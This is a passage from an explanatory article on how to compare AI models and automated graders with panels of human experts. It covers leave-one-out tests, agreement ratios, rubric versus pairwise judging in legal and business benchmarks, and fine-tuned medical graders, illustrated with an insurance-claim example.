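| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

Akyürek and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were on a par with an expert, and chose o4-mini because it cost less. Its agreement with the experts is slightly higher than their agreement with each other by kappa, but slightly lower by macro F1.

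The experts' macro F1 and kappa are also inconsistent with each other. For yes-or-no labels, doubling macro F1 and subtracting 1 gives Scott's pi, and kappa is never lower than Scott's pi. The graders' figures are consistent with this. For o4-mini, 2 × 0.801 − 1 is 0.602, just below its kappa of 0.603. For the experts, 2 × 0.813 − 1 is 0.626, which is higher than their kappa of 0.589. If both of the experts' figures came from the same labels, one of them must be wrong. If their kappa is correct, o4-mini is about 0.01 ahead of them on kappa, but if their macro F1 is correct, it is at least 0.02 behind.

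The differences are small either way, and the published table has no confidence intervals. The results still support ruling out Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lower on both measures. Experts accepted almost 94% of the criteria as valid but often disagreed about whether a response had met one, with a kappa of about 0.6.

### Leaving one expert out

A fairer test gives the model and an expert the same target. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove one expert at a time and ask whether the model or the missing expert is closer to those who remain. The test has five steps:

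1. Remove one expert from the panel.
2. For each case, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the model's answer, and the share who gave the removed expert's answer.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the expert's, and how often the expert's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the expert's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
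5. Repeat for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose a model answers "pay in part" on the floor claim. If the removed handler would pay in full, three of the remaining nine agree with the model and five with the handler, so the handler is closer. If the removed handler would also pay in part, the two tie. If the removed handler would refuse, the model is closer, by three to none. Repeating this for each answer gives:

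| Model's answer | Model at least as close | Handler at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Pay in part | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Refuse | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For each expert, the real test counts results across many cases, rather than counting across experts on one case. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three experts and find that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. If only one senior expert is available, less experienced people can replace the panel. An insurer could then test whether the model or a trainee agrees more closely with the senior handler.

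The team tested six models on ten datasets, including summaries, climate articles and images of skin lesions. With the best prompting, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. On two of the three datasets labelled by experts, no model passed with a plain prompt. On the lesion images, the models judged colour well but shape poorly.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the size of the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for online crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough cases, a model that is at least as close to the other experts in 75% of cases can beat an expert who is at least as close in 90%. In their analysis of four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. A benchmark maker should choose the allowance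 before seeing any results and justify it by the harm a mistake could do. The expense of hiring oncologists, for example, is a weak reason to allow 0.2 on questions about cancer treatment.

The test also favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the panel's most common answer gets a perfect score. That is reasonable if the model's job is to supply one label per case, but it means a model can pass while ignoring every minority view. A related problem arises when one answer is very common. On one aspect of the summaries, experts gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model that also gave it nearly every time, was at least as close as an expert in 87% of cases, compared with about 45% for the other models. The team's remedy is to give more weight to cases with rarer answers.

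### Panels whose members rate different cases

The leave-one-out test needs the same experts to rate a shared set of cases, which many benchmarks don't have. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws a random sample of cases and three expert ratings for each, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It replaces one of the three ratings with the model's, calculates alpha again, and repeats the whole procedure many times. The model passes if the loss of agreement stays within an allowance in at least 95% of the samples:

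allowance = 0.1 × (1 − agreement between experts)

For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.6, replacing one of them may lower it by up to 0.04. Most of HealthBench's gradings would not qualify even for this test, because nearly all the cases have only two ratings.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. But on a dataset about loneliness, the human raters' alpha was 0.90, and adding any of the models lowered it to 0.61 or less.

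The best evidence for the test comes from a set of photographs whose true labels are known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This shows that the test can identify good annotators where right answers exist, but not that it can do so for judgement tasks.

In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. The floor claim illustrates why. Any two of three random handlers agree 40% of the time. If a model that answers "pay in full" replaces one handler, the two pairs that include the model agree 60% of the time, which raises the average across all three pairs to 53%. Researchers who want to keep the range of views can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model that raises agreement too much.

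The allowance grows as experts disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass the test if agreement between experts is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when this agreement is below 0.2.

### Dividing by the experts' agreement

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, turn the comparison into a single number:

relative agreement = average agreement between the model and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

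Seven resident physicians and eight language models gave three possible diagnoses for each of 360 medical dialogues. Because the diagnoses were free text, researchers trained software to decide whether two of them matched. One measure, relative precision, compares the first diagnoses. Another, relative recall, counts a match if any of the model's three diagnoses matches any of the physician's three. On either measure, a value above 1 means that the model agrees with the physicians more, on average, than they agree with each other.

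DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 1.15 for precision and 1.16 for recall. GPT-4o scored 1.13 on both, and Llama-405B scored 0.88 and 0.92. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 reliably outperforms experts on recall. That conclusion is too strong, because a ratio above 1 shows that a model's answers are typical, not that its diagnoses are better. On the floor claim discussed above, the model that always pays in full scores 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5.

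The team also defines an "optimistic" version, which divides the model's agreement with its closest expert by the agreement between the two experts who agree least. If pairs of physicians agree between 45% and 65% of the time, a model passes by agreeing with just one physician 46% of the time. Six of the eight models passed on recall. This version can rule out very poor models, but passing it is weak evidence that a model is good.

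The matching software also affects measured agreement. In one of the paper's examples, it treats pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis as the same diagnosis, although one affects the reproductive organs and the other the bladder. For half of the dialogues, an expert had played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. Checking which answers named that disease would give a second reference standard, which wouldn't depend on how typical an answer is.

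### Letting more than one answer be right

All of these tests assume that each expert has one answer. But a handler who would pay in full may also think part payment perfectly reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish between asking raters to choose one option, called forced choice, and asking them to mark every option they consider reasonable. Suppose the ten handlers did both, with these invented results:

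| Answer | Handlers who chose it | Handlers who consider it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 6 | 8 |
| Pay in part | 3 | 7 |
| Refuse | 1 | 2 |

A model that answers "pay in part" agrees with three of the ten handlers under forced choice, but seven would accept its answer. On another panel with the same 6–3–1 split, there might be nobody who would accept an answer other than their own. You can't tell from the split alone whether a panel has mild preferences or a real dispute.

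Forced choice can also make a grader look better or worse than it is. People who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable may usually pick "no", while a grader that also rates both as reasonable picks "yes", so the two appear to disagree when they don't. Guerdan and colleagues separate real differences in how people read the task from two causes of variation in ratings that aren't differences of opinion: careless errors and the way people pick one option when several seem right.

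In an experiment by Guerdan and colleagues, five commercial models rated online comments for toxicity. The grader selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several right answers. The size of this effect may not carry over to insurance or medicine, which are very different from rating comments. But asking experts for every answer they consider reasonable takes little extra time, since they have already read the case. Where that is impractical, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. However, experts may mark nearly every answer as reasonable, in which case almost any model would pass.

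### Why expert-expert agreement is not a ceiling

Borgohain and Mariathas describe disagreement between physicians as a "structural ceiling" on performance. Li and colleagues also write of performance ceilings, citing a medical benchmark called MedHELM. But in MedHELM, the combined ratings of several language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. A model's agreement with experts can exceed the experts' agreement with each other in two ways.

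A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, for example by giving the modal answer, as shown above. But a model that gives one answer per case cannot agree with a random expert more often than the average share of the modal answer, which is 60% for the floor claim. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimated a different limit from how well single raters agreed with the combined ratings, and warned that models might exceed it.

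The other way is by being right more often than the experts. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, consider tasks that have a right answer nobody can observe. Two experts agree whenever both are right. If each is right with probability *a*, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, they agree at least *a*² of the time. Therefore:

experts' average accuracy ≤ √(expert-expert agreement)

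HealthBench's physicians agreed with each other on 77.5% of cases, so if every case had a right answer, they could each have been right up to 88% of the time. A grader that was always right could then agree with each physician up to 88% of the time, over ten percentage points more than the physicians agreed with each other.

Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning for a harder test. They treat a model's agreement with the panel's vote as a lower bound on its accuracy, and call the model superhuman if that figure is higher than the upper bound on the experts' accuracy. If experts agree with each other 77.5% of the time, their upper bound is 88%, so the model would have to match the vote more than 88% of the time. Several models for classifying sentiment and logical relations between sentences passed.

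The argument holds only if, when the panel's vote is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the panel's error. A model trained on experts' labels may well not meet this condition. The dental AI system described earlier, for example, probably missed many of the same lesions as human readers. The test is meaningless for questions with no hidden right answer, such as what is fair to the homeowner.

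### Agreed and disputed cases

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it covers every case at once. Take the insurer with 100 claims, on 60 of which all ten handlers agree, while the other 40 split six to three to one. Two models with the same overall agreement can be very different:

| | 60 clear claims | 40 contested claims | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random handlers | 100% | 40% | 76% |
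| Model C | 87% | 60% | 76% |
| Model D | 100% | 40% | 76% |

Overall, both models agree with the handlers exactly as often as the handlers agree with each other. Model C always gives the majority's answer on contested claims, and the extra agreement this produces offsets eight mistakes on claims that no handler would get wrong. Model D makes no such mistakes, and on contested claims it agrees with a handler as often as another handler would. An insurer should prefer model D, for reasons that are visible only in the separate columns.

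Clear and contested cases also need different standards. On clear cases, the model should match the panel nearly every time, and someone should review each case where it doesn't. On contested cases, matching the panel means little, and it is more useful to check whether any expert gave the model's answer or would accept it.

The experts who sort the cases should not also provide the agreement rate that the model is compared with. If two physicians do both jobs, they agree on 100% of the "agreed" cases and 0% of the "disputed" ones by definition, so the model is bound to look worse than them on the agreed cases and better on the disputed ones. The chest X-ray study described earlier avoided this by using one group of radiologists to sort the images and another to check the labels. A benchmark maker could compare a model with the radiologists who checked the labels, separately for the agreed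 and the disputed images.

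## Asking experts to score against rubrics or to compare answers

Experts can judge open-ended work, such as a letter or a legal brief, using rubrics or pairwise comparisons, and the two methods can rank the same answers differently. In the main test so far, on legal work, comparisons did much better than rubrics, but the length of the answers may explain much of the difference.

### Three letters about the kitchen floor

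Suppose the insurer decides to pay for part of the kitchen floor, and three language models each draft a letter to the homeowner. A rubric gives 5 points for stating the decision, 3 for explaining the damp in the outside wall and 2 for saying how to complain to the ombudsman.

| Letter | Decision | Damp | Complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8/10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7/10 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/10 |

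HealthBench and PRBench both use rubrics of this kind. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, adds up the points over all its questions before dividing:

scoring rate = total points earned / total points available

A question worth 40 points therefore counts four times as much as one worth 10.

The weights can decide the result. If the rubric gave 2 points for the damp and 3 for the complaint, letter B would beat letter A by 8 to 7. Whoever writes the rubric settles part of the disagreement before any expert reads a letter. Letters also get no points for qualities the rubric leaves out. For example, letter C might be the only one that a worried homeowner could easily understand.

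In a pairwise comparison, a handler chooses the letter they would rather send. They can give clarity as much weight as they think it deserves, but the choice alone doesn't show why they preferred that letter.

### From choices to a ranking

Comparisons produce wins and losses instead of scores. Suppose 15 handlers compare every pair of letters:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 10–5 |
| B against C | 10–5 |
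| A against C | 12–3 |

The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into a ranking by giving each answer a strength, *s*:

probability that A beats B = *s*ᴀ / (*s*ᴀ + *s*ʙ)

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly. A should beat B with probability 4/6, or 67%, and C with probability 4/5, or 80%. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Researchers usually report the natural logarithms of the strengths, shifted to add up to zero, which here gives 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Real votes rarely fit exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the votes most probable.

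The model accounts for some answers facing harder opponents. Suppose a fourth letter, D, is compared only with letter C and wins 12–3. Its strength is 4, the same as A's, although nobody has compared the two. A plain win rate would put D ahead, at 80% to A's 73% (22 of 30), because D faced only the weakest letter.

A model that gives each letter a single strength works only if that strength holds for every expert. Suppose six of ten handlers want a full explanation and rank the letters A, B, C, while the other four want brevity and rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 6–4, and the fitted model puts A first with a 63% chance of beating C. All ten handlers have firm preferences, and four like A least, but the result looks like a mild preference for A. Ten handlers who could hardly tell the letters apart might produce the same votes.

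A panel's preferences can also be circular. Suppose one handler ranks the letters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three letters the same strength, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

### Separate leaderboards for attorneys

LegalBench2, the benchmark in which Guha treats legal quality as contested, could keep such differences visible. Several attorneys compare pairs of responses to each task, and the tasks include business deals, litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid. One proposal is to give each attorney a separate leaderboard. If each of the ten handlers above had one, six leaderboards would rank letter A first and four would rank letter C first.

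Neither Guha's abstract nor the project's page, LegalBench V2, reports results, so it is not yet clear how much the attorneys' leaderboards differ. The project page focuses on automated graders that predict which of two responses an expert attorney would prefer. In its example, one summary of a court opinion opens with the ruling and explains its limits in plain English, while the other buries the ruling and omits the limits. Almost any litigator would choose the first, so a grader could do well on such pairs without learning how attorneys differ.

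Building a separate leaderboard for each expert also takes a lot of data. If an attorney makes 150 comparisons among ten models, each model appears in only 30 of them, and a win rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 points. Two attorneys with the same taste could easily get different leaderboards.

### Thirty legal tasks, judged both ways

Yang and colleagues released JudgmentBench in May 2026 to compare the two methods directly. They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and the rubrics legal experts had written for them. Sixteen of the tasks concern business transactions and 14 litigation.

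To test the two methods fairly, the researchers created a standard that did not depend on either. They told a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers, with quality judged on six dimensions including precision, completeness and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

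| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which a lawyer favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks on which "excellent" beat "good" overall | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For each task, the rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with their order when all the lawyers' judgements are pooled. It is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

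The gap between the methods is much wider on this measure than on single pairs because pooling judgments magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level and they judge independently, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will favour it only about 64% of the time. Researchers who use three lawyers per pair should not expect a result near 0.908, because even with a 66.9% chance for each lawyer, a majority of three would favour the higher level only about 74% of the time.

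Whether comparisons save time also depends on the number of answers. Three answers require three rubric scores or three comparisons. Ten answers require ten scores, which would take about 47 minutes at the median speed, or 45 comparisons if experts compare every pair, which would take about 86 minutes. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't need every pair, so a benchmark maker can still save time by using only some of them, though the ranking will be less certain.

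### Length and the intended order

Nobody knows whether the "excellent" answers were the best. An attorney with over 30 years' experience thought the differences between levels were realistic, but when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better answer, it chose "excellent" over "good" only 69 times out of 100. The lawyers' 66.9% may therefore be partly due to mislabeled answers.

"Excellent" answers were also typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones, and always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the lower-quality answer to be longer than the other by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the altered pairs, and their preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

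If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half of this fall:

effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

remaining advantage = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

On this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for "excellent" answers. The confidence interval is wide, and other factors could account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the preference. Comparisons had beaten rubrics by 12.7 points on single pairs, so a length effect of 13.3 points could explain the whole lead. But nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and rubric scores may also rise with length.

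The lawyers may have preferred the longer, rewritten answers because they contained more useful analysis, not because of a bias toward length. In that case, the lawyers were right to change their minds and the labels were wrong. Either way, agreement with the intended order is a doubtful measure of how well lawyers recognise good work.

The poor result for rubrics may also be specific to these rubrics, some of which had only two criteria. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, the scores were equal about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria related to the six dimensions, but mostly to completeness. If all three answers covered the required points, similar scores were correct, and the rubric was measuring something other than the intended differences. In that case, averaging scores from more lawyers would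 have reduced noise without supplying the missing criteria.

Preferences also varied with experience. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice preferred the higher level in 74% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years preferred it in only 56%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or had less patience for it, but there were only seven of them.

JudgmentBench can't show whether the lawyers had different tastes, because more than one lawyer judged exactly the same pair of answers in only three cases. Two lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task usually read different versions of the answers. They favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, which shows no sign of agreement beyond the roughly 55.7% (0.669² + 0.331²) expected if each independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level.

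### Both methods on business advice

The choice of method hardly mattered in another study, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), which collected 413 questions about European business decisions and had two experts judge six models' answers to each. Every expert scored the answers on five general qualities, marked them against a checklist written for that question and ranked them by preference.

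The experts often disagreed whichever method they used. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, was 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings, 0.35 when the rankings came from their general scores and 0.43 when they came from their checklists. Ignoring ties, two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time with the first two methods and 72% with the checklist. Yet the average scores from all three methods ranked the six models identically. Ranking the models by number of first places instead changed only the order of the bottom two.

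These results may differ from JudgmentBench's partly because the answers came from six models of very different ability, not from one model told to do better or worse. Another possible reason is that each expert used all three methods on the same answers, so an overall impression of an answer could carry over from one method to the next. Yang and colleagues avoided this by having each lawyer use only one method per task.

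The study also shows how a checklist can favour the person who wrote it. For 33 questions, the experts who had written the question and its checklist also wrote an ideal answer. Other experts found that these answers met 94.9% of the checklist, while the best model met 61.9% across the full set of questions. The writers knew what the checklist required, and they had revised the question or the checklist until a test model failed at least 40% of the checklist. The preference rankings are better evidence that the human answers were good, because the experts ranked them above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

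### Law professors and their colleagues

Experts can also compare people's answers directly with models' answers. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors supplied questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook, answered all 40.

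The professors then compared pairs of unlabelled answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie or judge their own answers. Over 2,918 comparisons, they produced these results:

| Measure | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in comparisons between AI and professors | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| Rated harmful to learning | 3.5% | 12.1% |

Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and even the least enthusiastic chose them in 56% of comparisons. The professors' own answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI answers. The ranking at the top depended on the method of analysis. By win rate, no professor was clearly ahead of NotebookLM, but under the Bradley-Terry model, one professor ranked above it and behind Gemini.

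The instructions asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. This makes the comparison fair for quick questions after class but weak evidence about advice that a professor has time to prepare. The models were told to keep to the length of typical professors' answers, yet length was the strongest stylistic predictor of which answer won. The AI answers won more often than a statistical model based on length, clarity and other features predicted, so style did not fully explain their wins.

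Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a shared professional standard. When at least two professors compared the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about cases or statutes, and 65% on both hypothetical cases and legal doctrine. These rates exceeded the minimum the researchers calculated from Gemini's win rate.

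Agreement above that minimum is weak evidence of a shared standard, because under the researchers' formulas it can never fall below the minimum. If four professors split two to two, two of the six possible pairs agree, so agreement is 33% and the minimum is 0%. An even split therefore counts in favour of a shared standard, while a unanimous vote doesn't, because agreement and the minimum are then both 100%.

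A better baseline is the agreement we would expect if the professors chose independently, each with the same general preference for Gemini. Gemini won 74.2% of its comparisons on hypothetical cases, so two such professors would agree about 62% of the time (0.742² + 0.258²), just below the actual 65%. On cases and statutes, expected agreement is about 65% and actual agreement was 68%. The gap is wider on policy questions, where the professors agreed 77% of the time, compared with an expected rate of at most about 65%. Policy questions rarely have a single right answer, so lawyers may agree on what makes a good argument even when they disagree about the conclusion.

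Professors chose a colleague's answer over an AI one more often when other professors rated that colleague's answers highly, which is some further evidence of a common standard. But only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and they came disproportionately from top-ranked law schools, so the whole profession may not share their standard.

### An hour for each comparison

The law professors needed about 45 seconds per comparison in a trial run, while the experts in *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, averaged over an hour. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, with tasks that take a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's and explained their choice in writing. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the original test, matched or beat the professional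 47.6% of the time.

Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as the law professors did. An extra hour therefore didn't increase agreement much, although the work was far longer and more varied than an answer to a student.

The comparisons were not completely blind, because the researchers removed model names from files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Presentation also affected the results. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout, raised its win rate by five points. Better layout may be a real improvement in a slide deck, since a client will notice broken formatting, but a higher win rate need not reflect better analysis.

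One of the main weaknesses of comparisons is that a win rate alone doesn't show why a model lost. The written reasons make up for this. Patwardhan and colleagues used them to find that models most often lost because they didn't fully follow the instructions.

A win rate also counts a slightly weaker answer and a dangerous one as the same loss. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they judged about 29% of the model's answers unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic. They thought 23% were better than the human's work. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. An insurer's letter that is a little too brief would count the same as one that promises the wrong amount, although only the second could lead to a legal dispute.

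### Combining the two methods

Rubric scores are easier to audit than comparisons. If a letter scores 7 out of 10, anyone can see which points it missed and argue that one of them shouldn't count. Experts comparing two letters can reward tact or good strategy that nobody thought to list, but the better of two bad letters still wins. Rubrics are therefore more useful for checking whether models are good enough, and comparisons are more useful for choosing among those that are.

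*LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses rubrics to select pairs of answers for comparison. Legal annotators write a rubric for each task, and a language model or fixed rules then score the answers. A pair enters the benchmark only if the preferred answer scores at least 10% higher than the other and ranks in the top half. A person then checks the preference against the rubric. Others can therefore examine the reason for each preference, but the score threshold excludes pairs with close scores, which are probably the ones on which lawyers would differ most.

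An insurer could use both methods and still keep the close pairs. A short rubric would cover requirements that nobody disputes, such as stating the correct amount and the right to complain. Handlers would then compare the letters that passed, in pairs of similar length, and write a line explaining each choice. If six of them wrote "explains the damp" and four wrote "short and clear", the insurer would know that the handlers wanted different kinds of letter, and could ask homeowners which kind they find more useful.

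## Automated graders in place of the panel

Experts can't judge every answer from every new model. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes for each rubric score. At that speed, scoring 5,000 answers from each of ten models would take one lawyer about 3,900 hours. Many benchmarks therefore use an automated grader to apply the rubric. These benchmarks measure a model against a prediction of what the panel would have said.

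### A copy of the panel

Automated graders are cheap. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, estimated that running one model on their 37 medical benchmarks, including automated grading, cost at most $805 to $1,850, depending on the model. A benchmark maker can also keep using the same grader, which makes scores from different years easier to compare, whereas a new panel may be stricter than the last.

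The usual test of a grader is how closely it agrees with experts on the same answers. Suppose an insurer's handlers score several hundred letters to homeowners, and the insurer trains a grader on some of the letters and tests it on the rest. If the handlers tend to be lenient with letters that leave out the right to complain, a grader that copies this habit will do better on the test than one that applies the rubric strictly, even if the handlers were wrong to be lenient.

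Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of automated graders in healthcare. Thirteen used no human experts, and the others typically used about three. Nearly three-quarters did not check for any bias, such as the grader favouring longer answers, the answer shown first, or answers from its own family of models.

### Nine thousand physician scores

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, made a much more thorough comparison. Their dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies. Eleven physicians had scored answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The team tested graders on five tasks:

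- published hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the score depends on how close a list of possible diagnoses comes to the right one;
- the Landmark cases, whose 19-point rubric rewards evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as the right answer;
- the Grey Matters cases, which ask how to manage a patient's care;
- consultation notes, where the score depends on how well the writer explains the diagnosis;
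- real emergency cases from a Boston hospital.

The published hospital cases and the emergency cases are scored from 0 to 5, and two scores count as agreeing if they are within one point of each other. On the other tasks, two scores count as agreeing if they are within 10% of the maximum score. The first column of the table shows the percentage of scores on which physicians agreed with each other, and the other columns show the percentage on which each grader agreed with the physicians' score.

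| Task | Physicians | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hospital cases | 92 | 87 | 74 | 83 | 82 | 92 |
| Landmark cases | 67 | 30 | 28 | 68 | 46 | 61 |
| Grey Matters cases | 95 | 71 | 84 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Consultation notes | 77 | 75 | 82 | 78 | 76 | 81 |
| Emergency cases | 88 | 87 | 91 | 86 | 87 | 91 |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini graded with the published rubrics but without training on the physicians' scores. Of the five tasks, Claude and Gemini each matched physician agreement on two, and GPT-5 matched it on none.

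Much of the disagreement came from models grading more strictly than the physicians. On the Landmark cases, Gemini awarded an average of 74% of the available points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 awarded 59% and Claude 57% for the same answers. With a tolerance of only 10 points, such strict graders were bound to disagree with the physicians often. Adding a fixed correction to each model's scores would not solve this, because strictness varied by task. Claude averaged 17 points below the physicians on the published hospital cases but four points above them on the emergency cases.

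The comparison also slightly favours the graders, because the team compared physicians with each other but compared graders with the physicians' average score or a final score the physicians had agreed on.

### Training a grader on a few cases

The last column of the table is for PrecepTron, which Buckley and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The team kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of extra ones for each rubric, using scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. PrecepTron is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, so patient records don't have to leave the hospital.

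Most of the physicians' scores were high. To stop the grader from giving everything a high score, the team repeated the rarer examples with low and middling scores up to five times each during training. Without the repetition, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while raw agreement fell only from 79% to 77%. These figures are averages over three training runs.

Fine-tuning raised raw agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians on three of them. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

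On the Landmark cases, PrecepTron improved from 46% to 61% but remained below the physicians' 67%. The gap in weighted kappa was wider, at 0.80 against 0.92. Training used 93 answers to two cases, and the test used 185 answers to only four others. The published confidence intervals treat those answers as independent, but there are about 46 answers per patient, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. On the Grey Matters cases, PrecepTron reached 80%, well below the physicians' 95%.

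On the emergency cases, the grader's raw agreement rose from 87% to 91%, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, from just above the physicians' 0.66 to below it. Raw agreement counts every difference of more than one point as a single miss, while weighted kappa uses quadratic weights, so one five-point error counts as much as about six two-point errors. Fewer but larger errors could therefore produce this pattern. Part of the fall may be chance, since three training runs averaged a kappa of 0.63.

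### Copying a panel's leniency

On the published hospital cases, physicians awarded an average of 88% of the available points, while GPT-5, Gemini and Claude awarded between 71% and 80%. Training a grader on the physicians' scores makes it as generous as they were. This raises its agreement with them, but doesn't show whether the physicians were too generous or the untrained graders too harsh.

One of the paper's examples suggests that PrecepTron can be too generous. GPT-5 saw only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. It suggested atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) caused by an overactive thyroid, atrial fibrillation caused by age, and a related rhythm disorder. The correct diagnosis was a hole between her gullet and the sac around her heart, caused by treatment for atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave the list 5 out of 5, a score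 meant for lists that include the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgement and say the physicians who gave the training scores may have been lenient too. It looks more like a clear mistake, because a doctor who treated only the heartbeat would miss a life-threatening injury.

PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new human grading. In two of them, GPT-4 had done about as well as physicians with ordinary resources, or better. These results are good evidence that PrecepTron preserves differences between groups of answers, but weak evidence that the findings are right, because, as the team acknowledges, it applies each study's original standard instead of judging the medicine afresh. If the original physician graders gave too much credit for a long list of diagnoses, PrecepTron probably does too.

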